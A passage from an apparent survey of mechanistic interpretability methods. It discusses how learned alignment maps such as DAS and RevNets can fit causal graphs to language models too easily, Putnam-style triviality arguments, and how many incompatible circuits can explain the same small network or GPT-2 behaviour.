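The second experiment tested a graph that researchers had seriously proposed, MIB's graph for adding two-digit numbers. It computes the sum of the ones digits, the sum of the tens digits and whether to carry a one. In 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so the graph carries a one and outputs 91. In 18 + 11, there is nothing to carry. Copying the carry variable from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should therefore give 81.

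Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99% of these sums right, but plain rotations had failed to find a carry variable in it. A more flexible map produced the predicted answers with high accuracy, most reliably at layer 20. Someone could easily conclude that the model stores the variable and that rotations are too limited to find it.

Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to make the carry swap change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9. Every version succeeded in at least 96.6% of tests. A swap could turn 91 into 84 as well as 81, although no sensible method of addition subtracts 7 when there is nothing to carry. The method would have succeeded whether or not the model used a carry variable, so its success with 10 is little evidence that the model uses one.

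They also mapped the plane formed by the two adjusted coordinates. For each point in the plane, they took a random test prompt, moved its state to that point and recorded how the output changed. In both experiments, the ordinary states lay in a region where the output didn't change. The two kinds of input differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. As a control, they made the same map for real subject-verb agreement in number. There, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, and the same direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output. The linear map can stretch the plane and change its angles, so the position of the ordinary states is better evidence than the right angle between the diagonals.

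Finally, they removed the plane from the model's state during addition. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, varying by 0.13 points. The model can therefore add almost perfectly without the supposed carry variable. As Sutter and colleagues note, the model might compensate for the loss, as GPT-2 does when backup heads replace the name movers. It may also represent the carry non-linearly, or add by another method.

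### Why a part can do more than the whole

In the name-position experiment, swapping along one direction of the residual stream had a larger effect than copying the entire vector, which includes that direction. Results like this are common, and researchers have taken them as a sign that the learned direction isolates a variable especially well. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a different explanation.

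Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let w be the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate of the state. To first order, meaning that we treat the output as changing in a straight line, copying the whole state has an effect of w · Δ. Swapping along a direction d of length 1 has an effect of

(w · d)(d · Δ)

If we split the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to the effect of the whole state. So one direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the others together push the output the opposite way.

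For a state with two coordinates, where Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the best single direction lies halfway between Δ and w, at 22.5° to each.

| Part copied | Change in the state | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Halfway direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.21 |
| Direction perpendicular to it | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.21 |

The second coordinate is the same in both runs, but swapping along the halfway direction raises it by 0.354. Copying the rest of the state would undo this change. The extra effect therefore comes from a change that isn't present in the source run. If w is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole state has no effect, while swapping along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues describe this situation, in which the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant.

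The rest of the state can also offset the effect of copying one part for a legitimate reason. For example, a network that adds X + Y to Z outputs 9 on both the base input (2, 3, 4) and the source input (5, 2, 2). Copying X + Y from the source into the base run raises the output to 11, but copying the whole state leaves it at 9 because Z falls by 2. Copying X + Y alone has the larger effect even though it isolates a real variable.

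Tanyel and Ayvaz checked whether a second variable tied to the noun could explain their results on grammatical agreement, since the standard sentence pairs change both the noun and its number. With pairs that changed only the number, DAS still exceeded the effect of the whole input in all 84 combinations of model and task. That rules out such a variable, but these pairs can't separate number from other features of the plural form.

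### Whole-state patching as a reference

Whole-state patching copies the entire state and involves no training, so it can't add an effect created by a training objective. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore use it as the reference for learned directions. They measure effects as multiples of T, the change in the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer when the experimenter replaces the whole input.

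At the readout, the last state before the output, whole-state patching has an effect of exactly T. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS there on tasks from six published sources in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. With the usual cross-entropy objective, the learned direction's effect exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and its median ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times T across models. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the direction makes the source's answer more probable, even after it has matched the source run.

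They then changed only the objective, keeping the same initial directions and penalising the squared difference between the learned effect and T. The median result came within 3% of T. The size of the effect at the readout therefore depends largely on the training objective.

The network determines how much room there is for excess. When all pairs of inputs share one gradient direction at an angle θ to the average change in the state, the largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to the whole, is

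½(1 + 1/cos θ)

This gives 1.21 at 45° and about 3.3 at 79.7°, the median angle on tasks with two possible answers. The angle measured before any training predicted the largest effect with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model.

Inside the network, whole-state patching at one location usually has a smaller effect than T. Across six small models, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations, typically by about 0.14 T. Some of the directions DAS found work by making later attention heads attend to a position they otherwise would not. Fixing all later attention patterns to their base-run values removed 58% of the total excess, but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

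Training with T as the squared-error target still produced an excess at these locations. Using the local effect of whole-state patching as the target brought the learned effect close to that value. This confirms that the objective controls the size of the effect, but it doesn't show that the direction holds the right variable, since training would push any direction's effect towards the target. The difference between the average states of two classes of input, a direction that needs no such training, also came close to the whole-state effect on most tasks.

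These results change how to read published rankings. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, scores methods by how far their interventions shift the log odds. DAS comes first, with a median score between two and three times that of whole-state patching. An error in the released code mixes up token positions on 19 of the tasks, so Tanyel and Ayvaz looked at the other ten separately. On those ten, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods beat it in 76 of 600. After they corrected the error and retrained DAS at five sizes, it still led on all 19 affected tasks.

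They also rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models and found that essentially all of DAS's lead was the amount by which it outscored whole-state patching at the same places. So the lead doesn't show that DAS is better at locating variables. CausalGym's own control, which subtracts a method's score on arbitrary labels, supports this conclusion. By that measure, DAS was no better than whole-state patching on the median task at seven of the nine model sizes.

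Benchmarks that report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can hide the excess, because IIA counts a swap that barely changes the answer the same as one that changes it by a wide margin. If both methods get every pair right, they therefore receive identical scores.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that researchers report three things with any learned effect:

1. The effect of whole-state patching at the same location. Since a location may matter only in combination with another, they also swap it together with one other part of the same layer and use the larger contribution.
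2. The ratio of the learned effect to this reference. Researchers should attribute anything above 1 to the direction that the objective chose, and should not count it as stronger evidence about the location.
3. Whether the reference is clearly above zero. If it isn't, the learned effect is no evidence that the network uses the location.

They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention held fixed. The table shows the result for Qwen2.5-0.5B judging the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". All effects are given as multiples of T.

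| Location | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Second "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Readout | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

The whole-state effects suggest that the model relies more on "sweet" at layer 2 than on "cherished" at layer 10, whereas a map of the learned effects alone would suggest the opposite. Almost all of the excess at "cherished" depends on changes in attention, but none of it does at the readout, because no attention heads remain after that point.

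### What the checks can rule out

Testing on new sentences can rule out a direction that only fits its training examples, but not a parasite feature, because a link between gender and verb number works equally well for nouns that weren't used to train the map. Removing the disconnected part of a direction shows whether the effect depends on activity that nothing later in the model uses. A parasite feature can pass this check too, since the model may use gender for other purposes.

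Plotting the plane is a better test for parasites, because it shows whether ordinary inputs already lie where the graph predicts. But it works only when the learned map has about two coordinates, and Sutter and colleagues report only one faithful control. Training the same map to produce absurd results, such as a carry worth 7, is easier to apply elsewhere. If this training succeeds, success with the sensible graph is weak evidence for that graph, although it could still be right. If the training fails, the method is at least not flexible enough to fit any graph to the model.

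Ablation is most informative when it greatly reduces accuracy. If removing a subspace reduces accuracy much more than removing random directions does, the model depends on something in that subspace, though not necessarily the variable in the graph. A small drop could mean either that the model doesn't use the subspace or that another part of the model compensates for its removal.

Comparison with whole-state patching exposes inflated effects, but a misleading direction doesn't always have an inflated effect. In the three-neuron network, patching the misleading direction and patching the whole state both change the output from 1 to 5, so the ratio of their effects is 1. If a location holds two real signals that cancel, whole-state patching shows no effect there and can't reveal either. The comparison is also valid only when the swap should produce the source's own answer. The carry swap should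 turn 91 into 81, whereas copying the whole state from 18 + 11 would push the model towards 29, so whole-state patching can't show how large the effect of a true carry variable should be.

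## Whether any algorithm can be matched to any network

Parasite features can arise even when researchers permit only linear alignment maps, and the definition of causal abstraction permits any invertible map, however complicated. Long before anyone tested causal graphs on neural networks, philosophers of mind met a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

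### A rock that runs a program

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through the argument using a machine that alternates between two states, A and B.

Radiation from outside keeps altering a rock, so its exact physical state never repeats. Each of the seven minutes between 12:00 and 12:07 therefore has its own range of states, s₁ to s₇. If "A" means s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "B" means s₂, s₄ or s₆, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as an automaton that alternates between A and B would. The same method works for any other automaton. So if having a mind is only a matter of implementing the right automaton, the rock has a mind.

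Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched only one run of the machine, whereas an implementation has to get right what would happen in every state, including those that never occur. The rock would have to go from A to B reliably, but a small change in its surroundings could have sent it into some other state. The machine may also have rules for states that this run never visits, such as a rule that C is followed by D, and Putnam's mapping doesn't match those states to anything in the rock.

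This demand is weaker than it seems. Chalmers shows that any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. The clock ticks reliably through a series of states, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. We let the ticks stand for A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and for C, D, C, D when it is at 2. Had the dial been at 2, the object would have gone from C to D, as the rule requires. Chalmers therefore turned to automata whose states have several components. As Geiger, Harding and Icard describe his account, each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must influence one another as the components do.

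Constructive abstraction, in which each variable has its own group of neurons, imposes much the same requirement. According to *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, defenders of computational theories of the mind generally accept that unrestricted mappings would be fatal to those theories, and they respond by adding constraints. These constraints may not remove the problem entirely. Shagrir (2012) argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that the stricter theories are still consistent with a weaker version of Putnam's claim. In work on neural networks, researchers apply an alignment map before they group anything, and an unrestricted map brings back the freedom that Chalmers tried to remove.

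### A theorem with five assumptions

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that meets the five assumptions below. That is, there is always an invertible alignment map under which every interchange intervention on the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. This includes interventions that swap several variables at once and those whose source run already contained a swap.

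1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of language models, because a prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary.
2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights has this property with probability 1, if its numbers have unlimited precision. Real computers round their numbers, and the proof doesn't extend to trained weights, but earlier success in recovering text from its embeddings suggests that models lose little in practice.
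3. At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it. A transformer could fail here, because its final vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so some tokens might never get the highest score. Researchers who looked for such tokens found that they are rare.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. It needs a neuron for each variable, in layers that follow the order of the computation, and a spare neuron in every layer. A graph with a handful of variables fits easily into a modern language model.
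5. The network solves the task. Few models do so without any errors, but a researcher can leave out the inputs that the model gets wrong.

None of the five concerns how the network solves the task.

The proof relies on the network using only a small part of the space of activation vectors. Countably many inputs produce only countably many states, but the space contains uncountably many points, so whoever constructs the map can choose what happens at all the others. For the three-number adder, for example, the map could give each input a serial number made of its digits and write that number into two coordinates. The base (2, 3, 4) becomes (234, 234) and the source (5, 2, 6) becomes (526, 526). The first coordinate is supposed to hold P.

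Swapping it gives (526, 234), a combination that no input produces. But the two numbers identify both inputs, so we can work out what any algorithm would output. If the graph adds X and Y first, P is 7 and the output should be 11, so we define the inverse map to send (526, 234) to a state from which the network outputs 11. If the graph adds Y and Z first, we send the pair to a state from which the network outputs 10. The third assumption guarantees that such states exist. Because a network's output changes continuously with its state, there are uncountably many of them, so each swap can have a different one.

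In this construction the map carries out the entire algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer. The construction resembles Putnam's mapping, but it also gives the correct result for every swap. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones.

A map of this kind is a huge lookup table, which Sutter and colleagues compare to extreme overfitting. The theorem gives no reason to expect that anyone could learn such a map from a sample of inputs, or that a learned map would work on new ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether the problem arises in practice.

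### Good scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues returned to the hierarchical equality task, in which a network must decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, and trained networks with three layers of 16 neurons. They compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and the researchers pick the best ones for each variable. The linear map is the rotation that DAS learns. The non-linear map is a RevNet, a neural network in which every step is reversible.

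With rotations, the graphs that contain one or both comparisons fit much worse in the third layer than in the earlier layers, as in the original DAS experiments, but with the RevNet they fit almost perfectly in all three. So the finding that the comparisons are located in the early layers depends on the choice to use rotations.

The graph that only copies the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map, even though the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. The network still held the information, since 1.28 million random inputs all produced different states. But inputs with the same comparison results produced states that were very close together. In the third layer, the smallest distance between two such states was about a forty-fifth of the smallest distance between states from inputs whose results differed. The RevNet could fit 1,000 training examples with an IIA above 99%,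 but it never got past 55% on a training set of 1.28 million, so it was probably too small to memorise the distinctions it needed. Geiger, Harding and Icard take the difficulty of learning such maps as a sign of how contrived they are. That fits the copying graph, but the RevNet had no such difficulty with the other two graphs.

The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% even on networks with random weights, where guessing would give 50%. This result is more troubling because these networks can't do the task, so they contain no solution for a map to uncover. They also don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption.

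In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to hold the variables of different algorithms in their second layers, so they knew in advance which algorithm was correct for each network. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs matches too. One algorithm checks whether the first two pairs both match, checks whether the last two both match, and returns "true" if either check succeeds. The other checks the middle pair by itself, checks separately whether either outer pair matches, and returns "true" if both checks succeed.

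| Algorithm built into layer 2 | Its own IIA, rotation | IIA of the other algorithm, rotation | IIA of the other algorithm, RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two joint checks | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | almost 1.00 |
| Middle pair and outer pairs | about 1.00 | about 0.65 | about 1.00 |

Rotations identified the right algorithm for each network, but RevNets fitted both algorithms to both networks. The test somewhat favours rotations, because training had placed each variable in its own group of neurons, where a rotation could easily find it. This explains the rotations' success better than it explains the RevNets' failure to tell the algorithms apart.

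The same thing happened with real language models. For indirect object identification, the researchers used a graph with one variable, which records whether the person giving the mango was named first or second at the start. They tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn the task, but RevNets matched the graph to all four sizes. The match was perfect for every size before the language models were trained. It was worse for the two smallest models after training, possibly because their activation vectors had bunched together in a few directions.

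Pythia's developers saved copies of each model during training, so Sutter and colleagues could follow the 410-million-parameter model as it learned. The model starts to get the task right at around step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet fitted the graph almost perfectly at every stage, including the start. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only later. Rotations improved roughly as the model did and came close to a perfect fit only at the end. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

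These tests used new sentences but the same names the map was trained on. When the researchers trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the RevNet failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the RevNet still scored perfectly and rotations did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had apparently depended on the particular names it was trained on, much like the lookup table in the proof, while training the language model had given it something that also applies to new names.

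### Choosing which maps to permit

Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who permit only linear maps will miss any variable that a network stores in another way. If they permit powerful non-linear maps, a high score is weak evidence for a graph, because a wrong graph could score just as high. If one graph scores 85% with a rotation and another scores 95% with a small RevNet, there is no accepted rule for deciding which is the better explanation.

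Most researchers resolve this by allowing only linear maps. This restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activation vectors. Some restrict the maps further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires linear maps into and out of each layer's representation that never lengthen a vector, which limits how much a map can amplify a weak signal.

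There is a good deal of evidence for the hypothesis. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that used linear methods to find variables in arithmetic, sentiment analysis, factual recall, grammar and other tasks. But they point out that all these studies assumed linear methods would find the relevant variables if they existed. Linear methods can't find non-linear variables, so their successes are little evidence of how common those are. A separate argument for the hypothesis, familiar from neuroscience, is that later parts of a system can easily read out and use linearly decodable information. Neuroscientists disagree about this argument, and have called linear maps both too permissive and too restrictive.

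The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences and found that they stored each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position as the vector's order of magnitude. If a and b are the directions for the symbols A and B, and the scale is 1 for the first position and 0.1 for the second, the network stores AB as a + 0.1b and AA as 1.1a. Because both positions use the same directions, no rotation can give the second symbol its own coordinate, though a non-linear map easily can.

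It is less clear whether large language models do anything similar with a variable they use. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no example in a pretrained model. The circle of weekdays isn't one, because it lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. The Othello model seemed to need a non-linear description until researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "the opponent's", so a failed linear search may also mean that the graph has the wrong variables. But *Parasite Features* cites a growing number of studies whose findings may go beyond the linear hypothesis, and recommends more expressive maps for difficult tasks when simple ones fail.

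Another option is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes some years earlier, because a large enough probe can learn a property from its training labels instead of finding it in the network. To correct for this, some researchers trained the same probe on arbitrary labels and measured how well it did. Others reported accuracy across a range of probe sizes, or counted the bits needed to describe the labels with the probe's help. Researchers did not agree on any of these solutions, and Sutter and colleagues show that alignment maps raise the same problem.

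The complexity of the alignment map is still informative for comparing networks. An eight-layer RevNet can match the graph to an untrained Pythia model, so its success on the trained model isn't evidence of anything the model learned. A rotation succeeds only on the trained model, and that difference must be due to training. Sutter and colleagues say this pattern inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. The comparison also can't show which of two rival graphs the trained model follows, since both may become easier to fit as it learns.

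Requiring the map to work on new inputs is a stricter test, and it did distinguish the trained Pythia model from the untrained one. But the evidence comes from one task and one kind of new input. The untrained model's map still worked on new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on what the researcher chooses to vary.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining a behaviour

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They hold that a system implements an algorithm whenever some translation, however bizarre, makes the algorithm an abstraction of the system. They rely on the interventionist view of explanation, on which explaining something means being able to say what would happen if things were different and, in principle, being able to control it. With a map of the kind in the proof, an experimenter knows how to change each variable separately and what the network will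 then do. Excluding such a map requires a criterion other than control, such as a notion of which states are "natural" or an independent theory of what the network represents.

They think the second option affects what a researcher must say the network represents. By their criteria, part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can get the property wrong. The variables in the middle of a computation get their meaning largely from their causal role, and the graph describes that role. So a researcher who permits more maps, and therefore more graphs, also has to accept more claims about what the network represents.

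Some of these claims are strange. In the circuit that stores only the first comparison and the final answer, an experimenter can set the graph's B₁ only by rewriting one of the circuit's rules, so no set of the circuit's states can have the content "these two shapes are the same". Geiger, Harding and Icard have to assign that content to the act of changing the circuit, which they describe as indirect but causally meaningful.

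Another difficulty is deciding when a network has made an error. Imagine a network that follows the two-comparison graph except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. According to that graph, the network misrepresents the pair. But if we add the exception to the graph, the new graph fits perfectly and the network no longer counts as making a mistake. To say that the network has made an error, we must prefer the original graph even though it fits slightly less well, perhaps because it is simpler.

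Geiger, Harding and Icard think a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much. If we wanted to understand one fixed behaviour of one system, with every input listed in advance, they think an abstraction under some translation would be all we could ask for. But in practice we see only a sample of what a system does, the tasks that interest us rarely have sharp boundaries, and we may want to know how the system will behave after further training.

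They give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child has learned the two-comparison algorithm and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows. That prediction holds only if the arrows feed into the same internal variable as the faces did. A map tailored to the old inputs gives no reason to expect this, but a map that follows how the system handles information might. They see this as part of the case for linear maps in neural networks, though they expect that more complicated shapes than linear ones will need attention too, and that the right restrictions will differ between brains and machines and across kinds of task.

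Their position makes the theorem less troubling, but it doesn't determine which maps a researcher should use. It does explain why the test with new names matters so much. The RevNet for the untrained Pythia model made it possible to control the model's behavior on sentences with familiar names. That would be enough to count as implementing the algorithm on those sentences, but the RevNet's predictions failed when the names were new.

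### The wrong cause with every prediction right

A graph can also misdescribe a network even when the map between them is simple. Suppose a network has inputs X₁ and X₂, an internal unit copies X₁, and the output copies that unit, so X₂ has no effect on the output. Suppose also that we consider only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

A proposed graph could be a chain of three variables, each copying the one before, matched to X₂, the internal unit and the output. Every variable has the right value on both inputs. If an experimenter sets the internal unit to 0 or 1, the output changes as the graph predicts. The graph passes every test without any transformation of the neurons, yet it has the wrong input as the cause. The input (1, 0) would reveal the error, because the graph predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

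One could reply that every causal claim needs assumptions about the inputs. For any network and any finite set of tested inputs, we can construct a second network that behaves identically on that set but differently on some other input. It would then be unreasonable to reject the graph because it fails outside its range. We could instead add the condition "only when X₁ = X₂", under which the graph makes no false predictions.

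But the graph that starts from X₂ still gets the mechanism wrong, because the output depends on X₁ even when the two inputs agree. The input (1, 0) only reveals an error already in the graph. People study a network's mechanism partly to predict what it will do on inputs they haven't tried, and this graph is no use for that. Restricting researchers to linear maps doesn't help either, since leaving the neurons unchanged is the simplest linear map.

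In this small network, a researcher can solve the problem by changing X₂ alone and seeing that nothing happens. With text, it can be much harder to change one property while holding the others fixed, and the researcher first has to suspect that two properties have been varying together.

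## Whether several incompatible graphs can pass the same test

When a network has only two possible inputs, a graph that names the wrong cause can pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied what happens when an experimenter can try every input and every candidate explanation. They used networks small enough to search almost completely and counted the explanations that passed.

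The question is whether explanations are identifiable. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. For example, two numbers can't be identified from their sum alone. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if no other explanation meets the same standard of validity.

The count should include only competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A graph of attention heads and a finer graph of subspaces inside those heads needn't be incompatible, because they describe the network at different levels of detail.

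### Counting explanations of XOR

The network in their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

One way to explain a network is to find a circuit inside it and then interpret that circuit. Méloux and colleagues did this for a network that computes XOR. They tried every way of deleting neurons and connections, ran what remained as a separate network, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then worked through each circuit from the inputs to the output, looking for logic gates that each neuron could represent. A gate fits a neuron if some cut-off divides the neuron's activations into the 0s and 1s that the gate would produce from the values already assigned to its inputs. The circuits had 45,543 complete interpretations of this kind, an average of 535.8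 each.

The other way is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The study took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates, tried to match their intermediate steps to every possible group of neurons, and kept the matches with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. After discarding matches nested inside others, 159 perfect alignments remained, including some for each algorithm.

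Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network of the same size. The circuit's second hidden layer has two neurons, here called E and F, each with three activation levels.

| Neuron | Inputs (0, 0) | Inputs (0, 1) or (1, 0) | Inputs (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | middle | lowest | highest |
| F | middle | highest | lowest |

E means "the inputs match" with a low cut-off and "both inputs are 1" with a high one. F means either "the inputs are not both 1" or "exactly one input is 1". In one of the 24 readings, E stores whether the inputs match and the output reverses E. In another, F stores the XOR of the inputs and the output copies F. Both readings give the right answer for all four input pairs.

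But the two readings predict different results under intervention. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on (0, 0) and replaces F with its value on (0, 1). If the output depends only on E, it should stay at 0, but if it copies F, it should change to 1. At least one reading must fail. The search accepted both because it compared values only in ordinary runs. The 24 readings give the neurons only six different sets of values on the four inputs, so many readings differ only in what a gate would do with combinations of values that no input produces.

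The count of 45,543 therefore probably overstates how many explanations would pass experimental tests. The 159 alignments are stronger evidence because each has already passed a swap-based test, but some of them may be compatible with each other. Suppose a network computed "A or B" and "A and B" in its first hidden layer and copied both values to its second. Each value could then be matched to either layer, giving four alignments of one algorithm that all correctly describe the same chain of events.

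The finding that two different algorithms both fit one network perfectly is harder to dismiss. For the network with the 24 readings, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth, and four fitted. They score each formula by swapping one variable at a time and checking only the output, so swapping several together might still eliminate some of the four.

### Larger networks and more tasks

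Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks trained to compute various logic gates. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because they examined only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

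This growth is partly due to larger networks having many more subsets of connections. A network with two neurons in each hidden layer has 10 connections and about a thousand subsets, while one with five has 40 connections and about a trillion subsets. If even a tiny share of these subsets pass the test, the number of circuits will be large.

Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the researchers increased the number of gates learned at once to four, and didn't change significantly beyond that. They had expected the extra tasks to leave less of the network's structure unused. A language model is far wider than these networks but also performs far more tasks, and the toy results can't show which difference has the larger effect on the number of explanations.

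Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last four layers have only three, three, three and one neurons, while its first layers are much wider. In those last four layers, they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour. Each can be joined to the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many circuits. The problem therefore extends beyond logic gates, although the part they could search was as small as before.

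### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for alternatives to one they already have. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in GPT-2 that perform the IOI task when every other connection is set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, about twice as many as random selections of the same sizes would share. Both circuits ranked the right name above the wrong one every time.

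Twenty such searches produced circuits with an average of 929 connections, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them. But a circuit of just those 11 chose the right name more than 90% of the time, and a circuit of only three of them did so 86.7% of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that even these three aren't essential. Removing any one of them from the full model barely affects it, and when they ran separate searches on sentences that name the recipient first and sentences that name the giver first, they found good circuits without any of the three. But removing all three from the circuits already found for the whole task lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing, and a new search that excluded them found no circuit for the whole task with an accuracy above 80%. Circuits for the whole task therefore have more in common than their small overlap suggests.

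Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, we should expect circuits with little overlap. If each connection adds a roughly fixed amount to the right name's lead, many different sets of connections will have nearly the same total. For example, connections that contribute 5, 3, 2, 4 and 1 can be split into three sets that each total 5: 5, 3 + 2 and 4 + 1. The totals don't have to match exactly if the circuit only needs to put the right name ahead. Using another search method, the researchers compared this loose requirement with a stricter one, that the circuit reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The smallest overlap between any two circuits was 6% under the loose requirement and 34% under the stricter one.

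Circuits can also have different connections and still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies 75 circuits from Pythia models that had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. The task stayed the same while the researchers varied how common the words were. In the largest model, two circuits found with equally common words shared less than 40% of their combined connections on average. Yet connections that appeared only in circuits for one frequency range helped almost as much with other ranges. The methods can detect a difference when there is one, since they did so in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its rival circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so researchers can't assume either result in a new case.

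Some graphs that seem incompatible may describe different inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds that circuits for variants of one task can share few connections and work poorly on each other's examples. Its method first groups examples that the model seems to process alike and then looks for a circuit for each group, so two different circuits could both be right about their own examples.

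Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, made an exhaustive search possible in real language models by limiting it to 12 neurons at a time. Three small models correctly answered "Scar" when asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Their answer changed to "Simba" when Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 chosen neurons from a run that asked who the main character is. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each such group on about ten questions per model. In 17 of the 28 cases where copying the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too.

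This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model had only a small preference for the right answer, but in only 4 of 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, so the comparison is exploratory. Still, the neurons' effects were roughly additive, and a small effect is enough to change a close decision, so two separate subsets may each have enough effect without being two mechanisms.

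### One system with two sets of variables

Two graphs can also describe the same system through different variables. For example, the hierarchical equality circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard stores only the first comparison, D₁, and the final answer, D₂. Relabelling these variables gives each pair its own comparison, with B₁ equal to D₁ and B₂ equal to 1 exactly when D₁ = D₂.

| D₁, D₂ | B₁, B₂ | Output |
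|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

On the input (0, 0, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so in both graphs the two comparisons are 1 and 0, and the output is 0. If we set the first comparison to 0 in the graph with B₁ and B₂, both comparisons are then 0, so they agree and the output becomes 1. In the graph with D₁ and D₂, the output comes directly from the four inputs, so it stays at 0 when we set D₁ to 0.

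The graphs appear to contradict each other because "set the first comparison to 0" means a different operation in each. To set B₁ to 0 without changing B₂, an experimenter has to set D₁ to 0 and replace the rule for D₂ so that D₂ is 1 whenever x₃ and x₄ differ. They differ here, so D₂ becomes 1 and the output is 1. Setting only D₁ to 0 produces the state in the last row, where both B₁ and B₂ have changed and both graphs output 0.

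The two graphs predict the same result for any exactly specified operation on the system. They differ in which operations change one variable and leave the others alone. If D₁ and D₂ are two separate neurons, overwriting one neuron is a much simpler operation than replacing the rule that governs another. That is a reason to prefer the graph with D₁ and D₂, though its predictions are no more accurate.

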